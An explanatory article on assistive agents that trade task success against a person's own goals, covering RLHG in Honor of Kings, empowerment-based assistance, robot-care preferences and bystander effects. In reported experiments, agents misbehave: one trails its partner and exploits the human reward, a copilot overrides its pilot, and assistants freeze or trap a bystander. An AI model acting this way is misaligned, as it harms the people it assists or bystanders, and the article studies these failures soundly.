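# Balancing Task Success Against a Person's Own Goals in Assistive AI

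## The problem: an assistant that serves both a task and a person

An assistive agent is a program or robot that acts alongside a person to help them. It usually also has a job to finish, its *task objective*, such as winning a match, landing a craft or getting food onto a fork. The person's own aims, the *human goals*, may differ from that objective. For example, a player on a winning team may also want to be the one who made the winning move. Researchers, mostly in reinforcement learning and robotics, study how an agent can serve both and how much task success it gives up in doing so.

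*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese games company Tencent, presents the simplest version of the problem. An agent and a person stand on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and their joint task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person, walk through and take the coin itself, or it can pull the obstacle back so that the person takes the coin. In their conference slides, Gao and colleagues score the first outcome as one point for the task and none for the person's experience, and the second as one point for each.

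An agent that learns from the task score alone has no reason to prefer either move, because both earn the same score. The designer only needs to break the tie in the person's favour. Most of the difficulty in the field comes from cases where helping the person lowers the task score.

### When the two aims conflict

Gao and colleagues ran their experiments in *Honor of Kings*, a Tencent game in which two teams of five fight on a symmetrical map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three lanes guarded by turrets connect the two bases, and the jungle between the lanes holds monsters that give resources to whoever kills them. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy base. Besides winning, players also want a high "most valuable player" score, a part in the team's fights, resources for their own hero, and highlights, such as killing two or more enemies in quick succession.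 In the experiments, one person, or a program standing in for one, played with four agents as teammates. The matches with people lasted ten to twenty minutes.

The monsters are a mild case of conflict between winning and the player's own goals. When a player wanted a monster, an agent trained only to win competed for it and took it. An agent trained with the paper's method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), which rewards the agent for what it adds to the player's own achievement, left the monster alone and the player got it. The team gets the resource either way, so leaving it to the player hurts the team only if the agent's hero would have made better use of it.

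Gao and colleagues got a worse result when they trained an agent by simply adding the player's score to the task reward. The agent learned to follow its partner for the whole match, since staying close helped the partner join fights and collect highlights. In this test, the partner was a human model, a program trained to play like a person. The partner's personal scores rose, but the team's win rate dropped so far that the researchers left this agent out of later tests with real players.

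Similar conflicts arise with physical robots. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), asked 23 people to spear a bite of food with a fork on a robot arm, using four methods that ranged from plain joystick control to full automation. Full automation was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The robot did well at getting food onto the fork quickly, but this participant wanted a particular bite.

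### What "putting the human first" can mean

Designers who want to put the human first may mean advancing the person's goals, obeying the person's orders, or leaving the person in control. These often go together, which makes them easy to confuse, but an agent can do one and fail at another.

A mistaken order can conflict with the goals of the person who gives it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over if she tries to do so because it is going too fast in the snow. But it should not give control to a child who switches on manual driving by accident, since that would serve nobody's goals, including the child's. The paper also proves that blind obedience has a downside whenever the person giving the orders is not perfectly rational.

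When an agent does too much, it can help a person reach a goal but leave them with less control over how they get there. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Both get the person to the far end, but in the second case the robot controls the movement. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) measured something close to this. Its 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object while the system blended in its own commands, with a share of control that ranged from none to all. As the robot's share grew, the arm took shorter paths and the participants felt less in control of it. The robot and the person were heading for the same object throughout, so the extra help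 advanced the person's goal while reducing their feeling of control. In some trials with a large robot share, though, the arm took a nearly straight path and the participant still rated their control as better than neutral.

Collier and colleagues measured the feeling of control, but other researchers define control as the range of things a person could bring about, which they call *empowerment*. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates this with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more control, even if it never leaves its room. In the simplest version of the measure, which Du and colleagues use, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future situations an agent can reach. In a made-up example where the key-holder can reach eight situations and the other agent can reach two, their empowerment in base-2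 logarithms is 3 and 1, respectively.

This measure is attractive because an agent can increase a person's control without knowing what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares such an agent to a good parent, who equips a child to make its own decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. The paper also proves that greater control guarantees a higher minimum for what the person achieves *on average across their possible goals*. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over all outcomes, every situation is reachable and the agent looks far enough ahead. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a person who wants one particular thing today may be better off with an agent that fetches it than with one that preserves all their options.

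An assistant can also follow a person's orders while leaving them with less control. When it writes a whole module on request, it has obeyed, but it has also made many choices that the programmer never looked at. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes how the user then usually accepts a large block of code and spends time repairing the one part based on a wrong assumption. The same paper reports on a coding assistant trained to increase the user's influence over what happens next. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant.

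RLHG belongs with the work on advancing goals because its agents act on a score of how well the player is doing, not on the player's orders. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, however. A person may want control for its own sake, and Gao and colleagues count empowerment among the goals that such a score could include.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical signal. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The *reward* is the number it receives at each step, and the *return* is the total reward from the present moment onwards. In most cases later rewards count for less. This is *discounting*: the calculation multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), a little below one, for every further step of delay, so that the return at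 time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial for newcomers, gives an intuitive reason for discounting ("cash now is better than cash later") and a mathematical one: without it, an endless sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value. An agent that discounts can still give weight to distant rewards. Wukong, the *Honor of Kings* agent from which Gao and colleagues started, uses a factor of 0.998, so a reward about 350 steps ahead still counts for half its full value.

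The *value* of a situation is the return to expect from it, on average, under a given policy:

V(s) = the expected Gₜ, starting from situation s

With a person in the team the value depends on two policies, the agent's and the person's, so the same position on the map can be worth more beside a strong player than beside a weak one. The *advantage* of an action is the difference that the action makes:

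A(s, a) = (expected return after taking action a in situation s) − V(s)

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Each of these quantities can be computed twice, once from the task reward and once from a *human reward*, a score of how well the person is achieving their own goals.

The coin scene shows why the second calculation matters. As an invented example, suppose the agent initially pushes or pulls the obstacle with equal probability, and ignore discounting. The team gets the coin either way, so the task value is 1 and both actions have a task advantage of zero. Training on the task reward would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged. The human value is 0.5, because the person gets the coin half the time. Pulling has a human advantage of +0.5 and pushing has a human advantage of −0.5, so training on the human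 reward makes the agent more likely to pull.

### The trade-off curve and the cost of prioritising the human

When helping the person with their own goals reduces task success, no single policy is best for both the task and the person. The table gives invented figures for four agents that might play beside the same person.

| Agent | Matches won per 100 | Player's personal score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
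| A | 60 | 5 |
| B | 55 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 7 |
| D | 45 | 9 |

Nobody who cares about both winning and the player would choose C, because B does better on both. The choice among A, B and D depends on how many more lost matches one would accept for a higher personal score. If no other agent can improve on them, these three make up the *trade-off curve*, the set of best attainable pairs of task success and human-goal achievement. The technical name is the Pareto front, which *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) defines as "the set of all best possible compromises".

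Designers can skip the curve and combine all the objectives into one number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this tends to go. The engineers of a water reservoir, for example, attach a reward to electricity and penalties to floods and dry fields, train the agent, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. They have then seen only a few of the possible compromises, perhaps none of them close to the best, and they have made a choice that should have been left to the people who live with the reservoir. A single number also makes it hard to explain the agent's decisions afterwards. In the paper's example, a household robot has smashed a vase. If it keeps one overall score, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate scores, it could report that swerving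 would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and its owner could disagree with that trade-off.

The *cost of prioritising the human* is the task success of an agent that pursues only the task, called the baseline, minus the task success of the same agent when it serves the person. If A is the baseline, the cost is five matches in a hundred for B and fifteen for D. If C is the baseline instead, B's cost appears to be minus five, a gain for both the task and the person, although B has not changed.

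In published results, too, how well an agent that maximises a person's control performs depends on the baseline. Du and colleagues simulated a person walled in by four blocks at the centre of a grid, with an agent that could move the blocks. An agent that maximised the person's control got them to their goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. An agent that was given the goal from the start needed 1.91 steps, so leaving the person's options open took nearly three more. A third agent had to guess the goal from two wrong candidates. It succeeded in only 55% of trials, partly because it sometimes put a block on the person's goal square.

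The comparison also has to specify whose success counts. In a target-catching game studied by Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI Collaboration*, the agent that ignored its partner scored highest itself, while its partner scored lowest. The measured loss in task success therefore depends on whether we count the agent's own points or its team's. Milli and colleagues reverse the usual baseline by comparing a robot with one that follows every order. Their *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the first robot earns. Because the robot and the person share that reward, the person loses it when the robot always obeys.

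The natural baseline for RLHG is Wukong, the agent that Gao and colleagues retrained to help the player. RLHG wins somewhat fewer matches than Wukong but many more than the agent that trailed its partner all game. Wukong is an imperfect baseline, though, because its makers trained it to win in teams made up entirely of agents. A version trained to win alongside a person, with no regard for that person's own goals, might win more often than Wukong does in mixed teams. The comparison with Wukong would then understate how many wins RLHG gives up to help the player.

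## Finding out what the person wants and turning it into a score

An agent learns to help a person with their own goals only if its training rewards it for doing so. Designers can build that reward by asking people what they want and counting how often they get it. This suits games, where players can name their goals and the software already records the relevant events. When people agree on the goal but differ over how to reach it, as with washing or feeding, designers can score how the agent does the task. When the possible goals are too numerous or too hard to guess, designers can leave goals out and reward the agent for increasing the person's control over what happens next.

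### Asking players and counting events

Gao and colleagues surveyed 30 experienced *Honor of Kings* players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The survey listed eight goals: winning, a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, highlights, kills, few deaths, participation in team fights, resources and more visible information. Players could vote for up to five and add their own goals. The MVP score got the most votes, and winning, participation, highlights and resources were also in the top five. The researchers used winning as the task objective and built the human reward from the other four.

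The votes measure how many players care about a goal, but not how much they care. A player who chose both winning and a high MVP score did not say how many defeats they would accept for a better score. Gao and colleagues therefore had to choose the weights themselves. The table compares the weights in their human reward with those for the same items in the task reward.

| Human goal | What the score counts | Weight in human reward | Weight in task reward |
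|---|---|---|---|
| High MVP score | Killing an enemy hero | 1 | 1 |
| | Dying | −1 | −1 |
| | Assisting in a kill | 1 | 1 |
| | Damaging an enemy hero | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | The hero's health | 3 | 3 |
| Participation | Share of players in the team fight | 1 | none |
| Highlights | Two or more kills in quick succession | 2 | none |
| Resources | Red or blue buff (a temporary boost) | 1 | none |
| | Health cake (restores health) | 1 | none |

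The task reward has twelve other items, including gold, experience, attacks on turrets and 4 points for destroying the enemy base. Health and participation count throughout the match, while most of the other items in the table count only when an event occurs, so a weight of 3 on health does not make it three times as important as a kill.

Suppose a player kills two enemies in quick succession, assists in a third kill and then dies. Leaving aside damage, health and participation, the human reward is 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 4. With the task reward's weights, the same events are worth 2, because that reward has no item for highlights.

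The five items that represent the MVP score have the same weights in both rewards. The human reward applies them to the player's hero, but both rewards favour the same kind of play. A player who kills more and dies less usually helps the team win, so an agent that improves these numbers often helps with the task too. The conflict comes mainly from the remaining items. For example, the agent that followed its partner all match was raising participation and highlights, which the task reward does not count.

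This overlap probably makes the measured conflict between winning and the player's goals smaller than it would be for other goals. Some players might want to practise an unfamiliar hero or explore a risky strategy. Helping them could lead to many more losses than helping someone who wants kills.

The survey also produced one score for everybody, including players who had voted for something else. Gao and colleagues did not try to infer each player's goals accurately. They mention that a designer could instead learn a reward from people's feedback, which would allow for goals that are hard to put into words. But people's ratings can be a poor guide to their longer-term interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. An assistant that learns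 from short-term approval may therefore learn to weaken its users' control in the long run.

### Scoring how the agent does the task

In personal care, the goal is often obvious and the person mostly cares about how the robot pursues it. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds a person, washes their arm or lifts a weak arm. The simulated person can help, for example by moving their mouth towards the spoon. Besides the task reward, the robot earns a preference reward that depends on how hard it presses, how fast it moves and how often it makes a new contact. Counting new contacts discourages the robot from poking the person repeatedly.

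For force and speed, each simulated person has a preferred range. The robot gets full marks inside the range and fewer marks the further it strays outside:

preference score = 1 if x is within the range, and exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²) otherwise

Here x is the actual force or speed, c is the midpoint of the range and w is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, so c is 2.5 and w is 1. At 4.5 newtons the score is exp(−2), or about 0.14. The score drops from 1 to about 0.61 as soon as the force leaves the range. Because w depends on the width of the range, the same error lowers the score more for a person with a narrow preferred range.

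The designers divide a fixed budget among the preferences in proportion to how much the person cares about each. If force matters three times as much as speed, and nothing else earns points, force gets three quarters of the budget and speed gets one quarter. Because the person's weights only determine how the budget is divided, someone who cares mildly about both force and speed can generate as much preference reward as someone who cares intensely about both. Each new contact after the first also subtracts a small penalty.

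Hinckeldey and colleagues calibrate the budget to between 40% and 50% of the maximum reward per step, but their published upper limits vary more than that range. Preferences make up half of the combined maximum in scratching and bed bathing, and only about 29% in the other three tasks, where the budget is 40% of the task reward alone.

Even a large budget does not guarantee a serious conflict with the task. In scratching, the task reward is highest at a force of 3 newtons and a speed of 0.1 metres per second, both of which lie inside the default preferred ranges. A robot that does the task perfectly therefore also satisfies those preferences.

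Suppose instead that the person prefers a force between 1 and 2 newtons, an invented case that the benchmark allows. The force part of the task reward is proportional to (f/3) × exp(−f/3), where f is the force in newtons. If the robot presses with 2 newtons instead of 3, it keeps about 93% of the maximum for that part, while the preference score for force rises from about 0.01 to 1. A large preference reward can thus make the robot behave quite differently while reducing the task reward only slightly.

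When the robot and the simulated person trained together, adding preferences made no meaningful difference to their normalised scores. The robot had more trouble with unfamiliar partners. In one test, it trained with only the five simulated people who cared most about speed, and was then tested with 625 others. It did markedly worse with them, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences, even though the benchmark gives the robot the person's preferred ranges and weights as an input. Hinckeldey and colleagues made this test hard on purpose, and the gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more partners or with a random selection.

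The preferences were randomly sampled, so these results measure how well a robot satisfies a stated preference. They do not show whether people in care would list force, speed and contact among their preferences. A survey like the one in *Honor of Kings* could help answer that.

### Leaving the goals out

Du and colleagues based their 2020 method on the person's empowerment. Counting the situations that a person can reach, as in the example of the locked rooms, measures their control only when each action has a predictable result. The general definition also allows for chance:

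E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is a sequence of the person's actions starting in situation s, and S′ is the situation at the end. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the final situation, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. Their difference, the mutual information I, measures how much of the outcome the person's actions determine. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions.

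For example, suppose a person faces four doors, each of which opens when they push it. If they choose at random, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which door will open. Knowing their choice removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If instead one door opens at random whatever the person does, the outcomes are just as varied, but knowing the person's choice doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so their empowerment is zero.

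Du and colleagues add empowerment to whatever general reward the agent already has:

R = R_original + c × E(person's situation)

The original reward covers what does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The multiplier c sets how much the person's control counts, much as the balance weight does for a human reward.

They compared this approach with *goal inference*, in which the agent keeps a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each as it watches the person move. The table gives the full results from 100 trials of each method, with random goals and the person walled in at the centre of the grid. The average number of steps covers only successful trials, which makes the methods that often failed look better than they were.

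| Method | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, large set of candidates, with or without the true goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Cheaper approximation to empowerment | 100% | 6.71 |

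With a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference got the person to their goal in about half as many steps as empowerment did. A long list did as much harm as a wrong one. The gap between the methods was smaller when the person started in a corner with only two blocks around them. There, goal inference without the true goal on its list succeeded in 90% to 92% of trials, and empowerment succeeded in all of them.

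The approximation in the last row measures how widely outcomes spread when the agent simulates random actions. It is fast enough to use while a person is playing, but varied outcomes can raise the score even when the person doesn't control them. In the door example, it would score the randomly opening doors as highly as the ones the person controls. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes similar amounts of noise in every situation.

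The approximation still helped when 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an automatic copilot that could not see the landing site. They succeeded in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included empowerment, against 17% when it did not. With empowerment in its reward, the copilot learned to keep the craft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer.

Later work has largely replaced this way of estimating empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from 2024, tested Du and colleagues' method on grids with more blocks and found that it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The 2024 method measures *effective empowerment*, the control a person has given how they actually behave, instead of the most control they could have. It adds this up over time:

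effective empowerment = the expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a situation some random number of steps later, and γ is the discount factor. To estimate this quantity, neural networks learn to predict later situations with and without the person's current action as input. The agent earns a reward when including the action greatly improves the prediction, because the action then has a large influence on the future.

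This method beat both the 2020 method and a random assistant on the harder grids and in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. In one cramped kitchen it scored 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for the 2020 method. Its lead was smaller in a ring-shaped kitchen, where it scored 8.4 points against 6.0 and 5.7. All the partners in these tests were simulated, and the method needs to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

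*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Writing easily predicted code gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

To build the training data, the method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and asks how probable a language model finds the code that follows. It picks the longest continuation that satisfies

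−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

where η is a threshold that the designers choose. The assistant then learns to produce this continuation and nothing more. With η at 0.32, the value in the simulated tests, the continuation must have a probability above about 80%. The method needs no ratings and no guess about what the programmer is trying to build.

However, predictability is only a rough guide to control. Mathematically, the programmer's next piece of text cannot have more influence on the program than it has uncertainty, so predictable text has little influence. Unpredictable text can also have little influence. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

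In the study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer to use this assistant over an untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. They accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other model's. The assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. We therefore can't tell how much of the preference came from stopping at the right moment and how much from interrupting less. After a pilot study, the researchers had also raised η to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%, so the version people liked did much more than complete the obvious.

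### Wrong goals, harmful goals and bystanders

In Du and colleagues' grid, an agent that had guessed wrong and put a block on the person's goal could not discover its mistake. The agent learned about the goal only from the person's movements, so when the person stopped next to the block and waited, it got no more evidence and left the block there until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An agent rewarded for how much control the person had would have moved the block, because a free square gives the person more options. For this reason, Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

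Empowerment can also work against what a person wants, because many goals involve giving up options. Landing a spacecraft ends the flight, and when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered in the air. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one.

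A score can also accurately represent goals that are harmful. An agent rewarded for advancing them has no reason to hold back unless its task reward or another rule provides one. Gao and colleagues recommend scrutinizing the goals during development and restricting how others may retrain a released agent. A reward that leaves goals out can also be misused. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that reversing the sign of the empowerment reward produces an agent that reduces someone's control, which could serve to handicap political opponents.

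Helping one person with a harmless goal may still come at another person's expense. The tests in *Honor of Kings* could not detect this because each team had only one human player, so when the agent left a monster to that player, no other person on the team missed out on it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests whether helping a user can disempower a bystander. The user, the bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to help only the user. One version earns reward for the user's empowerment, and the other for helping with the user's inferred goal. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would have been with an assistant that acts at random.

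The table gives the share of random layouts in which the bystander lost control, with 100 layouts generated for each of four levels of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Reward for the user's empowerment | Reward for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

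The paper's percentages include any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would therefore score about 50%, so figures near that level are weak evidence that assistance usually harms bystanders. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. With the same abilities, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had a rate of only 27%, which shows how much the choice of reward matters.

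To explain this difference, the researchers suggest that the assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal may have treated the bystander's movements as interference, which it could remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

The bystander lost control in other ways too. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the trial. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner, trapped behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box, but it gained nothing from freeing the bystander because the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so it left the bystander there.

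The assistant can also be rewarded for the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tested this with equal weights for both people in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's success in reaching their own goals. Other weights are possible, and a designer who wants to protect bystanders has to decide how much less help the user should get.

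## Training the agent to add to what the person achieves alone

The obvious way to use a human reward is to add it to the task reward and train the agent on the sum. Gao and colleagues tried this with Human Reward Enhancement (HRE), the agent that followed its partner around for whole matches and rarely won. RLHG uses the same human reward but aims to credit the agent only for what it adds to the person's own achievement. RLHG did much better than HRE in simulation, but the explanation Gao and colleagues give seems, from the mathematics, to be at best partial.

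### Adding the two rewards

HRE starts as a copy of Wukong. Further training then adjusts it to maximise

J = V(s) + balance weight × V_H(s)

V(s) is the task value of a situation and V_H(s) is its human value, both calculated for the agent's current policy and the human model's policy. The balance weight determines how much the human reward counts. Gao and colleagues set it to 2.

The training method is *policy gradient*. The agent plays matches, and the algorithm then adjusts the parameters of its neural network so that actions that turned out well become more probable. Each action contributes an adjustment of

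∇log π(a | o) × [A(s, a) + balance weight × A_H(s, a)]

The first factor is the change in parameters that most increases the probability of action a when the agent observes o. The bracket adds the task advantage to the human advantage. HRE calculates the human advantage using an estimate of V_H(s), which a separate value network learns while the agent trains.

Gao and colleagues attribute HRE's constant following to misassigned credit. Players can achieve many of their goals unaided. If a player kills a monster while an agent stands nearby, the human reward goes up, and training may credit the agent for standing there. In the words of their conference poster, "Human rewards are assigned to agents without any assistance behavior." An agent could therefore collect a lot of credit by staying close to a capable player. Designers could try to rewrite the human reward to count only assisted achievements,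 but this would take expert knowledge of the game. RLHG instead estimates what the person would have achieved anyway and subtracts it.

### How RLHG works

In the first stage, four copies of Wukong play alongside the human model, and Wukong's policy stays frozen. A network learns to predict the human return from each situation in these matches. Gao and colleagues call this prediction, V⁰_H(s), the *human primitive value*. After 12 hours of training, they freeze this network too.

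The primitive value includes any help or hindrance from Wukong, so it is not quite what the person achieves alone. For example, because Wukong competes for monsters, an agent can add to the person's score just by leaving the monsters alone.

In the second stage, a fresh copy of Wukong learns to improve on the primitive value. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play with the human model, and the algorithm calculates the task return G and the human return G_H from each situation onwards.
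2. It calculates the task advantage, A = G − V(s).
3. It calculates the human gain, Δ = G_H − V⁰_H(s).
4. A second network, the *gain network*, predicts the average size of the positive gains in that situation, Δ̂(s). The algorithm subtracts this prediction to get the human advantage, Â_H = Δ − Δ̂(s).
5. It adjusts the agent's policy using A + balance weight × Â_H.
6. It updates the task value network. If Δ is above zero, it also updates the gain network. If not, the gain network skips that sample.

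In an invented example, a person playing beside Wukong can expect 10 points from a certain situation. The new agent leaves them a monster and they end up with 13, a gain of 3. If the gain network predicted a gain of 2, the human advantage is +1. With a balance weight of 2, this adds 2 to the action's task advantage. If the task advantage was −0.5, the total is +1.5 and the agent becomes more likely to leave the monster again. If the person had ended up with 11 points, the gain would have been 1 and the human advantage −1. RLHG can therefore discourage an action that helped the person, if it helped less than helpful actions usually do in that situation.

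The agent also has to recognise what the person is trying to do. Another part of the network compresses the person's last 16 steps of play into a summary, which feeds into both the agent's policy and the predictions of the person's score. This lets the agent respond to the person without access to the program or brain choosing their actions.

When Gao and colleagues trained the agent only in matches with the human model, it got worse at winning. They therefore made half of the training matches agent-only and used just the task reward in those. The agent can distinguish the two kinds of match by the task gate, an input set to 1 when it plays with the human model and 0 otherwise. HRE was trained on the same mixture, so the mixture can't explain why RLHG did better. The second stage took 40 hours on a cluster with 288 GPUs and 49,600 CPU cores.

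### The simulated comparison

To compare the methods, Gao and colleagues put four copies of each agent in a team with the human model. The opposing team always had four Wukong agents and another copy of the human model. When Wukong was the agent being tested, the two teams were identical, so each should have won about half the time. Each agent played 10,000 games, and the results cover five random seeds.

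| Compared with Wukong | HRE | RLHG |
|---|---|---|
| Team's win rate | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Human model's scores on the four goals | Higher | Higher, and the best of the three agents on most goals |
| How often the agent followed the human model | Most of the three agents | More than Wukong, less than HRE |

With 10,000 games, chance variation in the matches adds an uncertainty of only about one percentage point to a win rate near 50%. The paper's error bars reflect this variation but not differences between training runs, which could be larger because a run that goes wrong early may never recover. HRE's collapse is too large to be explained by chance in the matches, but five seeds give only limited evidence of how reliably it happens. Both agents also played with the human model they had trained with, so the test does not show how well they would play with an unfamiliar partner.

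RLHG won more often than HRE and also did better on most of the human goals. HRE was trained for both, so something beyond a trade of wins for higher personal scores must have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also looked at the gain network's predictions in two matches with people. In one, the RLHG agent accompanied the player to a highlight, and in the other it left a monster for the player. Both times the predicted gain was positive and peaked when the player achieved the goal. They take this as a sign that the gain network guided the agent towards helpful behaviour. The positive values are not evidence of this, because the network's last step takes an absolute value, so its predictions cannot be negative. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but it shows only that the network had learned when players tend to achieve their goals.

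### Why the average update is the same

An invented example shows what RLHG's subtraction does. In one situation, the person scores 6 if the agent helps them and 4 if it ignores them. The agent currently does each half the time, as the original agent did. The example leaves out the task reward and uses a balance weight of 1.

| | Helping | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 6 | 4 |
| HRE's human advantage (score minus the average, 5) | +1 | −1 |
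| Human gain (score minus the primitive value, 5) | +1 | −1 |
| RLHG's human advantage (gain minus the average positive gain, 1) | 0 | −2 |

HRE encourages helping and discourages ignoring, while RLHG only discourages ignoring and does so more strongly. But the difference between the two actions, which determines the average update, is 2 in both cases.

To check this, suppose the agent has one parameter, θ, the log-odds of helping. Raising θ makes helping more probable. When the odds are even, the factor ∇log π is +½ for helping and −½ for ignoring, so the average updates to θ are

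HRE: ½ × (½ × 1) + ½ × (−½ × −1) = ½

RLHG: ½ × (½ × 0) + ½ × (−½ × −2) = ½

The result holds for any number of actions and any probabilities. Suppose we subtract some quantity b(s) from every action's score, where b(s) depends on the situation but not on the action. This changes the average update by

−b(s) × Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −b(s) × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = −b(s) × ∇1 = 0

where the sum is over all the actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change. Researchers usually call b(s) a baseline, but *offset* avoids confusion with baseline agents such as Wukong.

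RLHG and HRE differ only in their offsets. If Q_H(s, a) is the person's expected return after action a, HRE's human advantage is Q_H(s, a) minus its average over all actions. RLHG first subtracts the primitive value and then subtracts the average positive gain, which was itself measured from the primitive value. The primitive value cancels out:

Â_H(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − (average of Q_H over the actions for which Q_H exceeds V⁰_H(s))

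The primitive value now only determines which actions count towards the average. If the agent improves so much that every action beats the primitive value, the average includes them all, and RLHG's human advantage equals HRE's.

The ordinary advantage already removes what the person would have achieved unaided, which is a problem for the explanation that HRE rewards the agent for it. Suppose a stronger player scores 106 with help and 104 without. HRE's average rises to 105, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. If the agent's choice makes no difference to the person's score, both advantages are zero. In any one match, an agent that did nothing useful may get credit because the person happened to play well, but in other matches it gets blame because the person played badly. RLHG does not remove this luck. Its algorithm calculates the gain from the return in a single match, so useless actions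 often count as positive gains under RLHG too.

### The filter on unhelpful actions

RLHG could still differ from HRE on average if it ignored unhelpful actions when updating the policy. Gao and colleagues write that the agent should learn only from actions with a positive gain, and their preprint describes a filter that removes the other samples from both the policy update and the gain network's training. But the printed equation for the policy update has no filter. The text of the conference version mentions the filter only for the gain network, and the step-by-step algorithm in both versions applies it only there. So the agents probably trained without a filter on the policy update.

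Such a filter would have done harm. In the two-action example, it would remove the −2 for ignoring the person and leave only the zero for helping, so the agent would learn nothing.

With more actions, the results could be perverse. Suppose three equally probable actions have gains of +3, +1 and −2. The average positive gain is 2, so RLHG's human advantages are +1, −1 and −4. Without the filter, the average update makes the first action much more probable, the second slightly more probable and the third much less probable, as HRE would. The filter excludes the third action, so the update makes the second action less probable even though it is modestly helpful and, to a first approximation, leaves the probability of the harmful third action unchanged.

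### What could explain RLHG's success

The average updates are equal if training uses exact returns and fresh matches and changes the agent only slightly at a time. None of these conditions holds in *Honor of Kings*, so two methods with the same average update can still produce very different agents.

The usual reason for choosing a particular offset is to reduce noise, but in the two-action example, RLHG's updates are noisier than HRE's. HRE's update to θ is +½ whichever action the agent takes, while RLHG's is 0 after helping and +1 after ignoring. Real matches involve much more luck than this example, and the networks' predictions are imperfect, so RLHG's updates may have been less noisy than HRE's in practice, though nothing in its formula gives a reason to expect this.

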